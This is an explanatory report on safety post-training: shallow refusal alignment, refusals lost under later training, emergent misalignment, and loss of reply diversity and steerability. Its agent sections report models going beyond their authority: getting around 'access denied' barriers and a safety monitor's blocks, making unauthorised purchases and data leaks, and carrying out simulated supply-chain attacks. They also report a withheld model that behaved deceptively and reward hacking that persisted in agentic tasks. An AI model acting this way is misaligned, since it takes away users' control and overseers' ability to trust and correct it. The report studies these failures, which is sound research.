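Training also changes some parts of a reply much more than others. Researchers can measure where a trained model differs most from its base model because the KL divergence for a whole reply is the sum of the expected divergences at each token (a word or piece of a word).

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. They paired each of 330 harmful instructions with a harmful answer and compared the two versions' predictions for every token of that answer. The predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones. Safety training had made the models very likely to begin with a refusal, but had done much less to change what they would write once a harmful answer was under way.

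The opening words of a reply have a large effect on whether the rest is harmful. The Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. Making its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate to 2.1%. For Gemma, the same opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models learn from ordinary text that people who start by declining don't usually go on to help, so training can bring a model close to a good safety score by teaching it only the opening.

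Qi and colleagues call this *shallow* safety alignment and offer an explanation for each type of training. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example replies, and nobody naturally writes a reply that starts giving harmful instructions and then stops to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored only on replies it generates. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the start of a harmful answer, so training has few chances to penalise what would come next and teach the model to recover.

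This suggests that some of the remaining failures may happen when a small random departure from the usual opening leads the model to behave much like the base model. To address this, Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns back to a refusal. After this training, the model's differences from the base model extended further into the reply, and it was more robust to several common attacks.

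The models in that study have about 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI now uses safe-completion training, which scores the content of the whole reply and so may reduce the dependence on a stock opening. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they would need to compare the probabilities of the base model with those of the trained one, and the leading developers don't normally release the weights of either.

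### Why models forget refusals

Stock refusals may also be easier to lose. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) studied why models lose their safety behaviour during later training, even on harmless data. They first compared the openings of replies to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of replies to harmless instructions but more than 20% of replies to harmful ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct used the same opening in half of its replies to harmful instructions.

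One explanation is that a fixed refusal is an *outlier*, an output that is unlikely under the model's usual way of writing and has little connection to the request. To test this, researchers trained one model to give a fixed refusal to harmful prompts and another to give a fixed, unrelated sentence. Both models learned their sentence almost perfectly within about 100 steps, which suggests that the first learned its refusal in much the same way as the second learned a meaningless response. The refusal also required a far larger adjustment to the model's output layer than a natural reply explaining what was wrong with the particular request. The size of the gradient, which measures how strongly an example pushes on the weights, was 58.6 for the fixed refusal and 7.3 for the natural reply.

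The researchers then used natural replies as safety examples, a method they call NEST. They measured harmful replies after safety training and again after further training on harmless data. Here are the results for two of the base models, compared with training on hard refusals.

| Model and safety examples | Harmful-response rate after safety training | Rate after further harmless training |
|---|---|---|
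| Qwen2.5-7B, hard refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, natural replies | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B, hard refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B, natural replies | 10.5% | 70.1% |

Models trained on natural replies were safer both before and after the further training, and most of their final advantage existed before it began. But the table only weakly supports the claim that models forget natural replies more slowly. For Qwen, the rate rose by 30 percentage points with natural replies and by 26 with hard refusals. For Mistral, it rose by 60 and 63 points. In another comparison, using safety prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, the rate rose less with natural replies, by 26 points compared with 38.

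Even the best of these models went on to give harmful answers to more than half of the harmful requests. These are small research models with a single round of safety training, so the rates are weak evidence about commercial assistants. But the results do suggest that better refusals are not enough to make safety last.

### When good behaviour in chat does not carry over

The failures described so far involve requests that safety training was meant to cover. Others occur because the situation differs from those in the model's training. The training objective applies only to the training requests, so the model's behaviour elsewhere depends on how it generalises.

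Suppose the person recovering from an eating disorder asks a chatbot for a fasting target and gets a careful, supportive reply. They then ask an agent, a model that can take actions with software tools, to cancel their grocery deliveries for the next ten days. The risk is similar, but the second request doesn't ask about health and calls for an action rather than an answer. A model that learned about eating disorders only from conversations might simply cancel the deliveries.

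In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in which safety training improved the model's behaviour in chat, but the model still misbehaved in agentic tasks. A developer who tested only conversations would have wrongly concluded that the training had fixed the problem.

One response is to train on agentic situations too. OpenAI says that it taught Astra what common sense looks like when a model acts as an agent. It then tested Astra on workplace tasks built after training. When there was a barrier such as an "access denied" error, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. When a separate model had just blocked a proposed action as unsafe, Sol tried to get past the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

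These results suggest that a developer can narrow the gap between chat and agents. They don't show how much of the improvement came from the agentic training, since OpenAI made many other changes between the two models. OpenAI also cautions against reading too much into a score of zero, because the tests cover only particular ways of breaking a rule and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

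### Narrow training with broad effects

Generalisation can also spread bad behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of insecure code and found that it became misaligned in areas unrelated to programming. The model gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, is different from an ordinary failure to refuse. The model could still decline directly harmful requests, so a standard test of harmful requests could miss the problem. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises this work and the research that followed.

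Other researchers later got the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In one case they trained only a rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to the weights that can change a layer's output along only one direction. If such a small change can shift a model's behaviour across many subjects, the model probably already contained something like a general tendency that the training could strengthen.

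However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the amount of misalignment varied considerably between questions. Some of this variation could be predicted from the model's activations on the questions before the narrow training. They also tried different learning schedules, hoping to find a version of the model that learned the narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned, but found no strong examples.

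Adding a term to the objective may work better. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* also describes work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who used a KL-divergence loss to find ways of fine-tuning a model that avoid broad misalignment. The reasoning is similar to that for the KL penalty in ordinary training. Examples of insecure code contain no information about how the model should answer questions on politics or power, but a penalty for departing from the original model can keep those answers from changing.

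Broad effects can also be good. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that rewarding good conduct in health conversations improved behaviour well outside health. Emergent misalignment therefore shows that training on a small, specialised dataset can have effects far beyond its subject, not that training always generalises badly. Developers need to test for both good and bad effects.

*Narrow finetuning is different*, an essay by safety researchers, raises a more basic objection to applying these experiments to commercial models, which are trained on a broad mixture of tasks. In narrow fine-tuning, the loss doesn't cover most of the model's behaviour, so strange behaviour can arise that a broader mixture would have corrected. Narrow training can also make its subject unnaturally prominent. One of the essay's authors trained models to believe false facts and found that they brought up these facts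 in only loosely related conversations. When he and his colleagues mixed in generic data, the models still believed the facts but seemed less preoccupied with them.

This is a good reason not to treat the insecure-code result as a forecast for commercial assistants. But the essay also gives counterarguments. Some companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data, which is close to what Betley and colleagues did, and developers' own post-training is much narrower than pretraining. A commenter on the essay suggests that every known stage of training after pretraining is narrow to some extent, and that the same faults appear in leading models. The risk probably depends on how much varied data surrounds the harmful examples. The essay recommends testing this by mixing the narrow data into a broad dataset and checking whether the misbehaviour still appears.

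### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can also take actions its user never authorised while carrying out a harmless task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI later simulated the use of Astra on its staff's coding tasks, and attributed such behaviour mostly to eagerness to finish the task and to reading instructions too permissively. Astra received 53% fewer of the more serious flags than Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval.

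OpenAI also tested agents in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. Each task could be completed safely. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases, compared with 3.4% for Astra. When OpenAI gave both models a written policy on when to stop and get the user's approval, Sol's rate fell to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%.

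The policy had its largest effect on unauthorised transactions, which fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for Sol. For Astra they fell only from 6.8% to 4.3%, so some remained even when the model was given an explicit rule. Astra's rate of data leaks did not fall (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). A written rule seems to help most when the model has not already learned the behaviour the rule requires, and the model must still work out whether the rule applies to each case.

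Outside evidence on Astra is less favourable. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it was more likely than Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A model can evidently stay within its authority more reliably than others in office work and less reliably in a cybersecurity exercise, so it is hard to say that one model is simply better at this than another.

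In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also fell short in how it told users about its work, and it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

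In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra continued without asking the user's permission or used external tools when this could be unsafe. It had also improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes the difficulty of keeping an agent within its permitted scope while letting it work through obstacles. The press accounts all draw on one Wall Street Journal report and give no failure rates, so it isn't clear how much worse the model was. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause. Rewarding persistence is a plausible cause, because having to ask permission, like a technical obstacle, keeps the agent from finishing its task.

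The right balance also depends on the user. Let q be the probability that the user would object to an action, L the damage if the agent goes ahead anyway, and c the cost of interrupting the user to ask. On average, the agent should ask when:

q · L > c

Suppose two people tell an agent to "sort out my trip to Lisbon", and it finds a cheap, non-refundable ticket. In both cases q is 5% and c is 1. One user travels for a company that pays for wasted tickets, so L is 10 and q · L is 0.5. This is less than c, so the agent should book. The other is a student spending their savings, so L is 100 and q · L is 5. This is more than c, so the agent should ask first.

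Both users could agree completely with the general rule that an agent must not exceed its authority, but they authorised different things with the same instruction. Training that rewards persistence in all cases has much the same effect as raising c for everyone, which makes the agent less likely to ask the student. To apply the rule correctly, the agent needs to estimate q and L for the person it is working for, and the instruction alone may not contain enough information for that estimate.

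## Does safety fine-tuning also narrow acceptable replies?

Besides leaving some unwanted replies in place, safety fine-tuning can remove replies that nobody objected to. Suppose a model has learned one warm, cautious answer to the fasting question and gives it in almost the same form to everyone. The answer is harmless, so the model would pass tests for harmful responses and over-refusal. But a user who wants two blunt sentences gets four gentle paragraphs, and a system that knows this preference can act on it only if the model can still produce the blunt version.

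### Three measures of variety

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, distinguish three properties that post-training can weaken:

- *Output coverage* is the range of acceptable replies that a model actually produces. If someone asks 100 times for a breakfast before a marathon and gets porridge 98 times, coverage is poor, however good the porridge.
- *Distributional alignment* is the match between how often a model gives each answer and how often some population does. If 60% of a town prefers tea, and a model answering as a resident picks tea 95% of the time, it covers the other answers but misrepresents the town.
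- *In-context steerability* is how well a model changes its behaviour to fit information in its input. After reading three of a user's blunt emails, a steerable model drafts a blunt fourth.

A model can have a narrow range of default replies and still be easy to steer. It might suggest porridge to everyone by default, but switch to eggs as soon as a user mentions disliking porridge. Steerability probably matters most for serving users with different preferences, because a narrow default does little harm if users can easily override it.

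To measure coverage, Sorensen and colleagues took 100 replies to each of 22 tasks with many valid answers and counted the distinct valid ones, a number they call the *yield*. For distributional alignment they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's distribution, P, and the target distribution, Q:

JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M)

M is the average of P and Q, and the divergence is zero when P and Q match. The measure of steerability is the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the answer a person chose. A lower loss is better.

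### What post-training cost three model families

The data came from more than 40 sources and covered over 90 tasks. They included individuals' answers to surveys, their ratings of chatbot replies, poems in a given form and random draws from numerical distributions. In many tasks, the model reads a description and several answers from one person, then predicts that person's next answer.

The researchers compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried three prompt formats on each post-trained model and kept the best result, so that an unfamiliar format wouldn't count against it. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On eight ordinary capability tests, presented in the same way, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The post-trained models could evidently still use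 examples in a prompt, but they did worse when the examples had to override what the model already expected.

Post-training affected Gemma's loss more than its accuracy when the model predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. Accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means the typical probability assigned to the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to 1.7%. The post-trained model's first guess was nearly as good as before, but it assigned almost no probability to the alternatives. This matters for people with less common views, because their answers are the ones the model nearly rules out.

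Sorensen and colleagues then trained the base models using their own method, also called Spectrum Tuning. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by many example outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict only the outputs. It must predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later outputs it can also use the earlier examples, so it learns to adjust its predictions. A fifth of the sequences omit the description, so the model must infer the task. The model trains on the data only once, to encourage it to learn how common each kind of output is rather than memorise particular ones.

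The table gives averages over the three families, on tasks that the Spectrum Tuning data did not include.

| Measure | Base | Post-trained | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield per 100 replies, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Yield, three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Yield, description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |
| Divergence from the target distribution | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
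| Loss on multiple-choice tasks (Spectrum-tuned = 1) | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 |

Spectrum Tuning reversed the losses from post-training on these measures and usually did slightly better than the base models. Its advantage over them in steerability is mostly in better probabilities. The loss was lower in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons, but accuracy was no different in 10 of them. Making the other models' sampling more random did not close the gap in yield. The Spectrum-tuned models still had the highest yield when the researchers chose the best temperature (the setting that controls this randomness) for each model.

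In another run, the researchers started from the post-trained models instead of the base models. The divergence was again 0.069, and the yield from a description alone was 33.4. About 39,000 training sequences were therefore enough to restore the abilities that ordinary post-training had damaged.

The method has drawbacks. Spectrum-tuned models perform about as well as base models on general tests but worse than post-trained ones, and they often ignore requirements such as "in five words". The main experiments also don't test refusals. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues found that further training on harmless data can erode refusals, so a developer would have to check for that before releasing such a model. Sorensen and colleagues leave open whether companies can offer very steerable models while keeping their safety constraints.

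### Similar replies from one model and from many

Research on the loss of variety in replies goes back at least to Kirk and colleagues (2023), who compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* that, in that study, reinforcement learning did better on unfamiliar kinds of request but gave less varied replies. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) note in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that repeated replies to one request became more alike, and so did replies to different requests.

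Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, also looked for similarity between models. They tested more than 70 models, concentrating on 25, and collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. They measured how similar the replies were using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's replies to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced an identical motto for a page about success and wealth.

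Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reproduced the measurement but disputed its meaning in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They asked 15 newer models for metaphors on 12 topics and found that replies from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. Jiang and colleagues had used the similarity of randomly paired replies, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference for the scale, but those replies have little in common because they answer different requests. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

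Some convergence remains after this correction. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. The models also repeat the same metaphors. When asked about time, the 15 newer models mentioned a river in 80.5% of replies.

People might do the same, since the river is among the oldest metaphors for time. Neither study compares models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The studies therefore show that models repeat themselves, but not that they vary less than the people they might replace. They also don't compare models before and after training, and Jiang and colleagues leave open what causes the repetition.

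### When less variety is an improvement

When a question has one correct answer, much of the variety in a model's replies consists of mistakes, and losing that variety is harmless. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss was of this kind by comparing the variety among all replies with the variety among correct ones. On short programming problems, only 38% of the drop remained when they counted just the correct programs. On a test of following precise formatting instructions, 83% remained, so most of the variety lost on that test was among replies that met the instructions.

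Creative writing is harder to judge. Sixteen stories from the base model had about as much variety as 6.9 completely different stories, compared with about 2.6 for the post-trained versions. Yet a judging model preferred the post-trained versions' stories in more than 97% of comparisons. Someone who wants one good story is better off with a post-trained version, but a group of readers with different tastes might not be. Picking the better of two stories can't detect that difference.

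Post-trained models are also much better at following a user's description. In Sorensen and colleagues' tests, they gave valid replies more than 70% of the time from a description alone, compared with less than 20% for base models. This explains the first row of the table above, where post-training doubled the yield. Most of that gain came from Llama, whose post-trained version averaged 24 distinct valid replies, compared with 5 or 6 for Gemma and Qwen. People usually describe what they want instead of supplying examples, so this row is closest to ordinary use. Even if a base model could in principle satisfy a user with unusual tastes, it would be of little use to them if it rarely answered the request.

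Post-trained models can still be steered. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, asked post-trained chat models to predict the views of particular groups. For Llama 3.1 70B, adding examples of a country's answers raised accuracy on an international opinion survey by about eight percentage points over naming the country alone. Predictions improved for Turkey and Jordan, showed no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and got worse for Brazil. These tests didn't include a base model, so they can't show how much steerability the chat models had lost.

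### Why training concentrates replies

One proposed cause is *typicality bias*, the tendency of annotators to prefer the more conventional of two equally good replies because it seems familiar. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), a paper on measuring diversity, credits the idea to other researchers and gives it as a reason to expect DPO to reduce variety.

The exact solution to the training objective shows how such a bias would work. Suppose the reward is the reply's real merit, v, plus a bonus for being likely under the starting policy:

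r(x, y) = v(x, y) + α · log π₀(y | x)

The positive number α sets the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the solution gives:

π₁(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(v(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". For two replies of equal merit, the last factor is the same, so training raises the starting odds between them to the power 1 + α/β. This makes the more common reply even more common, even if no annotator dislikes the other one. If the starting policy gives a conventional answer 60% of the time and an unusual one 40%, then with α = 0.5 and β = 1 the conventional answer's share rises to 65%. With β = 0.1 it rises to 92%.

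A small β also magnifies any other gap in the scores, as in the earlier example where a mild majority preference for warm answers nearly eliminated blunt ones. Some of these gaps may not reflect human preferences. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores tracked the average human rating less well when replies were of similar quality, and also when the raters disagreed. A reward model can therefore give different scores to two replies that people consider equally good, and training then favours one for no good reason.

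Narrow training examples can make a model's replies less varied before preference training starts. If a developer generates most of the examples with one or two existing models, the new model learns those models' habits along with their skills.

### How much of the loss comes from safety training?

All these causes could operate in training on any subject, including programming and tone. Most studies compare a base model with a fully post-trained one, so they can't separate the effect of safety data from that of the rest of post-training. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared Qwen3-14B before and after post-training on 200 questions, with ten replies to each. The average number of different answers per question fell from 9.26 to 3.58. The paper attributes this to alignment, but the post-trained version had also learned to follow instructions, among other things. The questions came from TruthfulQA,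 a test of common misconceptions, so some of the lost answers were presumably false.

The ideal comparison would be with a "helpful-only" model, which has the same training except for the safety data. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) notes that developers do not release such models to the public, and that even these models may have had some safety training.

Some developers of open models release a copy after each training stage, which allows a partial test. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 kinds of task. The Think line learned mainly from the written reasoning of two other models, and the Instruct line from broader data. The RL-Zero line went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in variety of meaning as a percentage of the base model's variety.

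| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training in the same order but lost variety at different stages, which suggests that the data matters at least as much as the method. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from Think's supervised fine-tuned checkpoint and recovered some of the variety lost there. RL-Zero's 93% suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce variety much, though the training also did little to improve the model's stories, which beat the base model's only about half the time. None of the three model lines isolates the effect of safety data.

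Janiak and colleagues came closer to answering this question. They started with LLaMA-7B, an older Meta model, after supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, and trained copies with several preference methods on a mixture of general and safety comparisons. On one unfamiliar set of harmful requests, the starting model gave harmful answers 91% of the time. This fell to about 2% with DPO or PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and to 46% with ORPO, which combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning. Every preference method except ORPO also made replies less varied in meaning, although the average of three diversity measures differed little between methods.

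Contrary to the paper's description, this design doesn't quite isolate the effect of adding safety comparisons, because the copies also received general comparisons and a new training method. A clean test would train two models with DPO, one with the safety comparisons and one without. ORPO's weak safety and preserved variety look like a trade-off between safety and variety, but they would also arise if ORPO had changed the starting model less.

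Safety data may also affect the style of harmless replies. An earlier PPO model trained on the same general data had become long-winded, but this one had not. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the safety examples may have weakened the preference for length. Some users would welcome shorter answers.

Developers may already have the models needed for a better test, such as the controlled pair OpenAI used to study safe completions, or its trait-trained model and matching comparison model. Sampling each model repeatedly on harmless open-ended requests would show whether the safer model in each pair gives less varied answers. The published comparisons cover safety, helpfulness and conduct, but not variety.

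The most tightly controlled experiment trained models on cultural values rather than safety. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, and held everything else fixed. They did this for both sides of six disagreements, using versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. Under supervised fine-tuning, the trained side almost immediately dominated the models' default answers. As training continued, the models also became worse at giving the other side's answer when explicitly told to. The effect spread to subjects left out of training and eventually to answers in the models' own words. It also appeared with DPO and reinforcement learning, and a weaker KL penalty made it worse.

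When steering failed, the models usually could no longer identify which answer fitted the requested view. Much less often, they identified the answer but didn't give it. Dierking and colleagues then trained the models only to identify which answer expressed which view. This restored much of the lost steerability and left the models' default answers mostly unchanged.

Training that always rewards one side is more extreme than a commercial training mixture, and the experiment doesn't show how much steerability real assistants lose. But safety data may be similarly one-sided on disputed subjects. If annotators always prefer the cautious answer about fasting, the model could become worse at giving a frank one, even when the developer allows it and the user asks for it. The recognition result suggests that a developer could fix this while keeping the cautious default.

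## Can one policy represent users who disagree?

A model that can still produce every acceptable reply has to choose one each time it answers. If it can't see who is asking, it has to choose the same way for everybody. How poorly this serves users depends on how often they actually want different things.

### How much people disagree

People disagree even about what is safe. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* by recruiting 123 people in the United States, balanced by age and ethnicity, to judge 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Every rater judged every conversation on 16 points, including harm, bias and misinformation. The researchers dropped 19 raters for careless work and counted a rater's judgement of a conversation as "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" on any point. Just over 60% of the remaining 36,400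 judgements were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

Aroyo and colleagues report many disagreements about individual conversations. Those totals alone don't show this, since they could also arise if everyone picked out the same third of the conversations as unsafe. The majority of raters also disagreed with in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these cases (30% of all conversations), the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". The experts may have recognised dangers that ordinary people missed or applied a stricter standard than the public wants, and the labels alone don't show which. These percentages also don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose provocative conversations and balanced the sample between safe and unsafe ones.

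*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on what people want from replies more generally. In late 2023, the researchers had 1,500 people born in 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers steered them towards personal values and controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect", which the software recorded as 1 to 100. Each rating has an anonymous user number, so researchers can see who disagreed with whom.

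No model came close to pleasing everyone. In the US sample, the most popular model was a participant's first choice 45% of the time when shown with three others picked at random, compared with 25% expected by chance. Preferences also varied by region, with one model ranking seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and another ranking seven places lower in Asia. Some of this variation could arise because people in different regions ask about different things, but Kirk and colleagues found that differences between people persisted when the conversation was effectively the same, such as when seven religious and seven irreligious participants all asked whether God exists.

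Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When the group was all men, the chosen model tended to suit the whole US sample less well. When the group was all white, the average rating across the population was slightly better than with a representative group, but non-white participants were worse off.

These figures describe a choice between 21 finished models, all now old and instructed to keep their answers to 50 words. A single well-trained model might suit more people than any of them did. All the participants also spoke English and worked for an online survey platform, so the study probably understates how much people differ worldwide.

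Before chatting with the models, participants wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. 49% mentioned truthfulness, and no other value reached 25%. The answers averaged 40 words, so they mostly show what came to mind first, and participants who didn't mention truthfulness may still care about it.

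Some people asked for things that others rejected, which is better evidence of conflict. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. One participant described a model refusing to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims backed by expert consensus, while others wanted unpopular views that they thought models were suppressing. The coding is somewhat subjective, and agreement between two coders was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

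Many participants also attached conditions, for example that an AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". A comparison between two replies can't record such a condition, but a single policy can follow it, because whether it applies depends on the user's request.

### When several replies are acceptable

People who disagree about the best reply may still agree that several are good enough. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tested this in Malaysia with 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three of their 20 participants marked each of three replies as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three people accepted two or more of the replies. A developer who trains towards a single winner would discard other replies that a majority accepted. The paper gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence.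 Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia in its wider form dates from 1963, so each answer makes sense from a different point of view.

The 79% figure doesn't show that the replies appealed to distinct, shared points of view. Participants accepted 65% of all the replies they judged. If each judgement had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two replies that a majority accepted. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On one prompt about a village proverb, all three people accepted a reply with practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation, not an insult.

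In the same data, 106 of the 107 prompts had a reply that a majority accepted, so a single policy could have given such a reply to each of them. With three judges, though, a majority can still leave one person in three dissatisfied.

### Opinions formed on the spot

Some recorded disagreement may not reflect stable preferences. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often answer without having a preference, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Survey researchers have known about this since the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers to the same political question months apart.

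PRISM happens to include cases in which one person rated nearly the same exchange more than once. Of 683 such pairs, 20% had scores at least 15 points apart. One participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts that people rated for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same request appeared in different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

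The researchers also classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical PRISM exchanges and attributed 57% of them to people who had no real preference. They chose cases whose scores differed widely, so the 57% isn't an estimate of how common such ratings are in the whole dataset.

This instability can affect safety labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Perhaps careful people notice more harm, but strict raters may also score as more consistent because ratings that are almost all near 100 can't vary much. A developer who filtered out inconsistent annotators could therefore adopt a stricter standard without meaning to. The paper does not establish whether such filtering would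 produce better models.

Asking the same people again can help separate real differences from noise. Suppose that 70% of all answers favour a direct reply and 30% favour a cautious one. Three quite different populations could produce this split:

| Population | Same person gives the same answer twice | Two different people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, choosing "direct" 70% of the time | 58% | 58% |
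| 75% lean towards direct and 25% towards cautious, each choosing their favourite 90% of the time | 82% | 58% |
| 70% always want direct and 30% always want cautious | 100% | 58% |

The 58% is 0.7² + 0.3², the chance that two independent answers match. Two strangers agree equally often in all three populations, so the populations can't be told apart from a dataset with one answer per person. The useful measure is how much more often people agree with themselves than with others. In the first population the two rates are equal, so there are no individual preferences for a model to learn.

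Researchers would need to wait long enough before repeating a question for people to forget their first answers. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend changing the wording and the order of the options, and checking whether people's answers to related questions are compatible. These tests miss false disagreement that arises when annotators interpret a term differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may be consistent while answering different questions.

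Inconsistency isn't always noise, either. The changing wishes of the person recovering from an eating disorder would look unstable on a repeat test, but those changes are important information about that person.

Nobody has yet run enough repeat tests to say how much of the disagreement in these datasets is stable. It is unlikely to be all noise, because views differ between regions and people expressed firm, opposed views in their own words. The calculations that follow assume stable preferences, so they show the most that a single policy could lose.

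### A 70/30 split

Suppose that 70% of users always prefer a direct reply to the fasting question, that 30% always prefer a cautious one, and that both replies are safe for everyone. The developer pools the comparisons without recording who made them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts score gaps into choice probabilities, the reward model learns a gap of:

ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.847

If the starting policy gives the two replies equally often, training multiplies the odds of the direct reply by e^(0.847/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. At β = 1, the odds become 7 to 3, so the model gives the direct reply 70% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds become about 4,800 to 1, and the model gives the direct reply 99.98% of the time.

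The table shows how often each kind of user gets the reply they prefer.

| Policy | Users who want direct | Users who want cautious | Random user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, β = 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% | 70% |
| Pooled, β = 1 | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Pooled, β = 4 | 55% | 45% | 52% |
| Knows the user's type | 100% | 100% | 100% |

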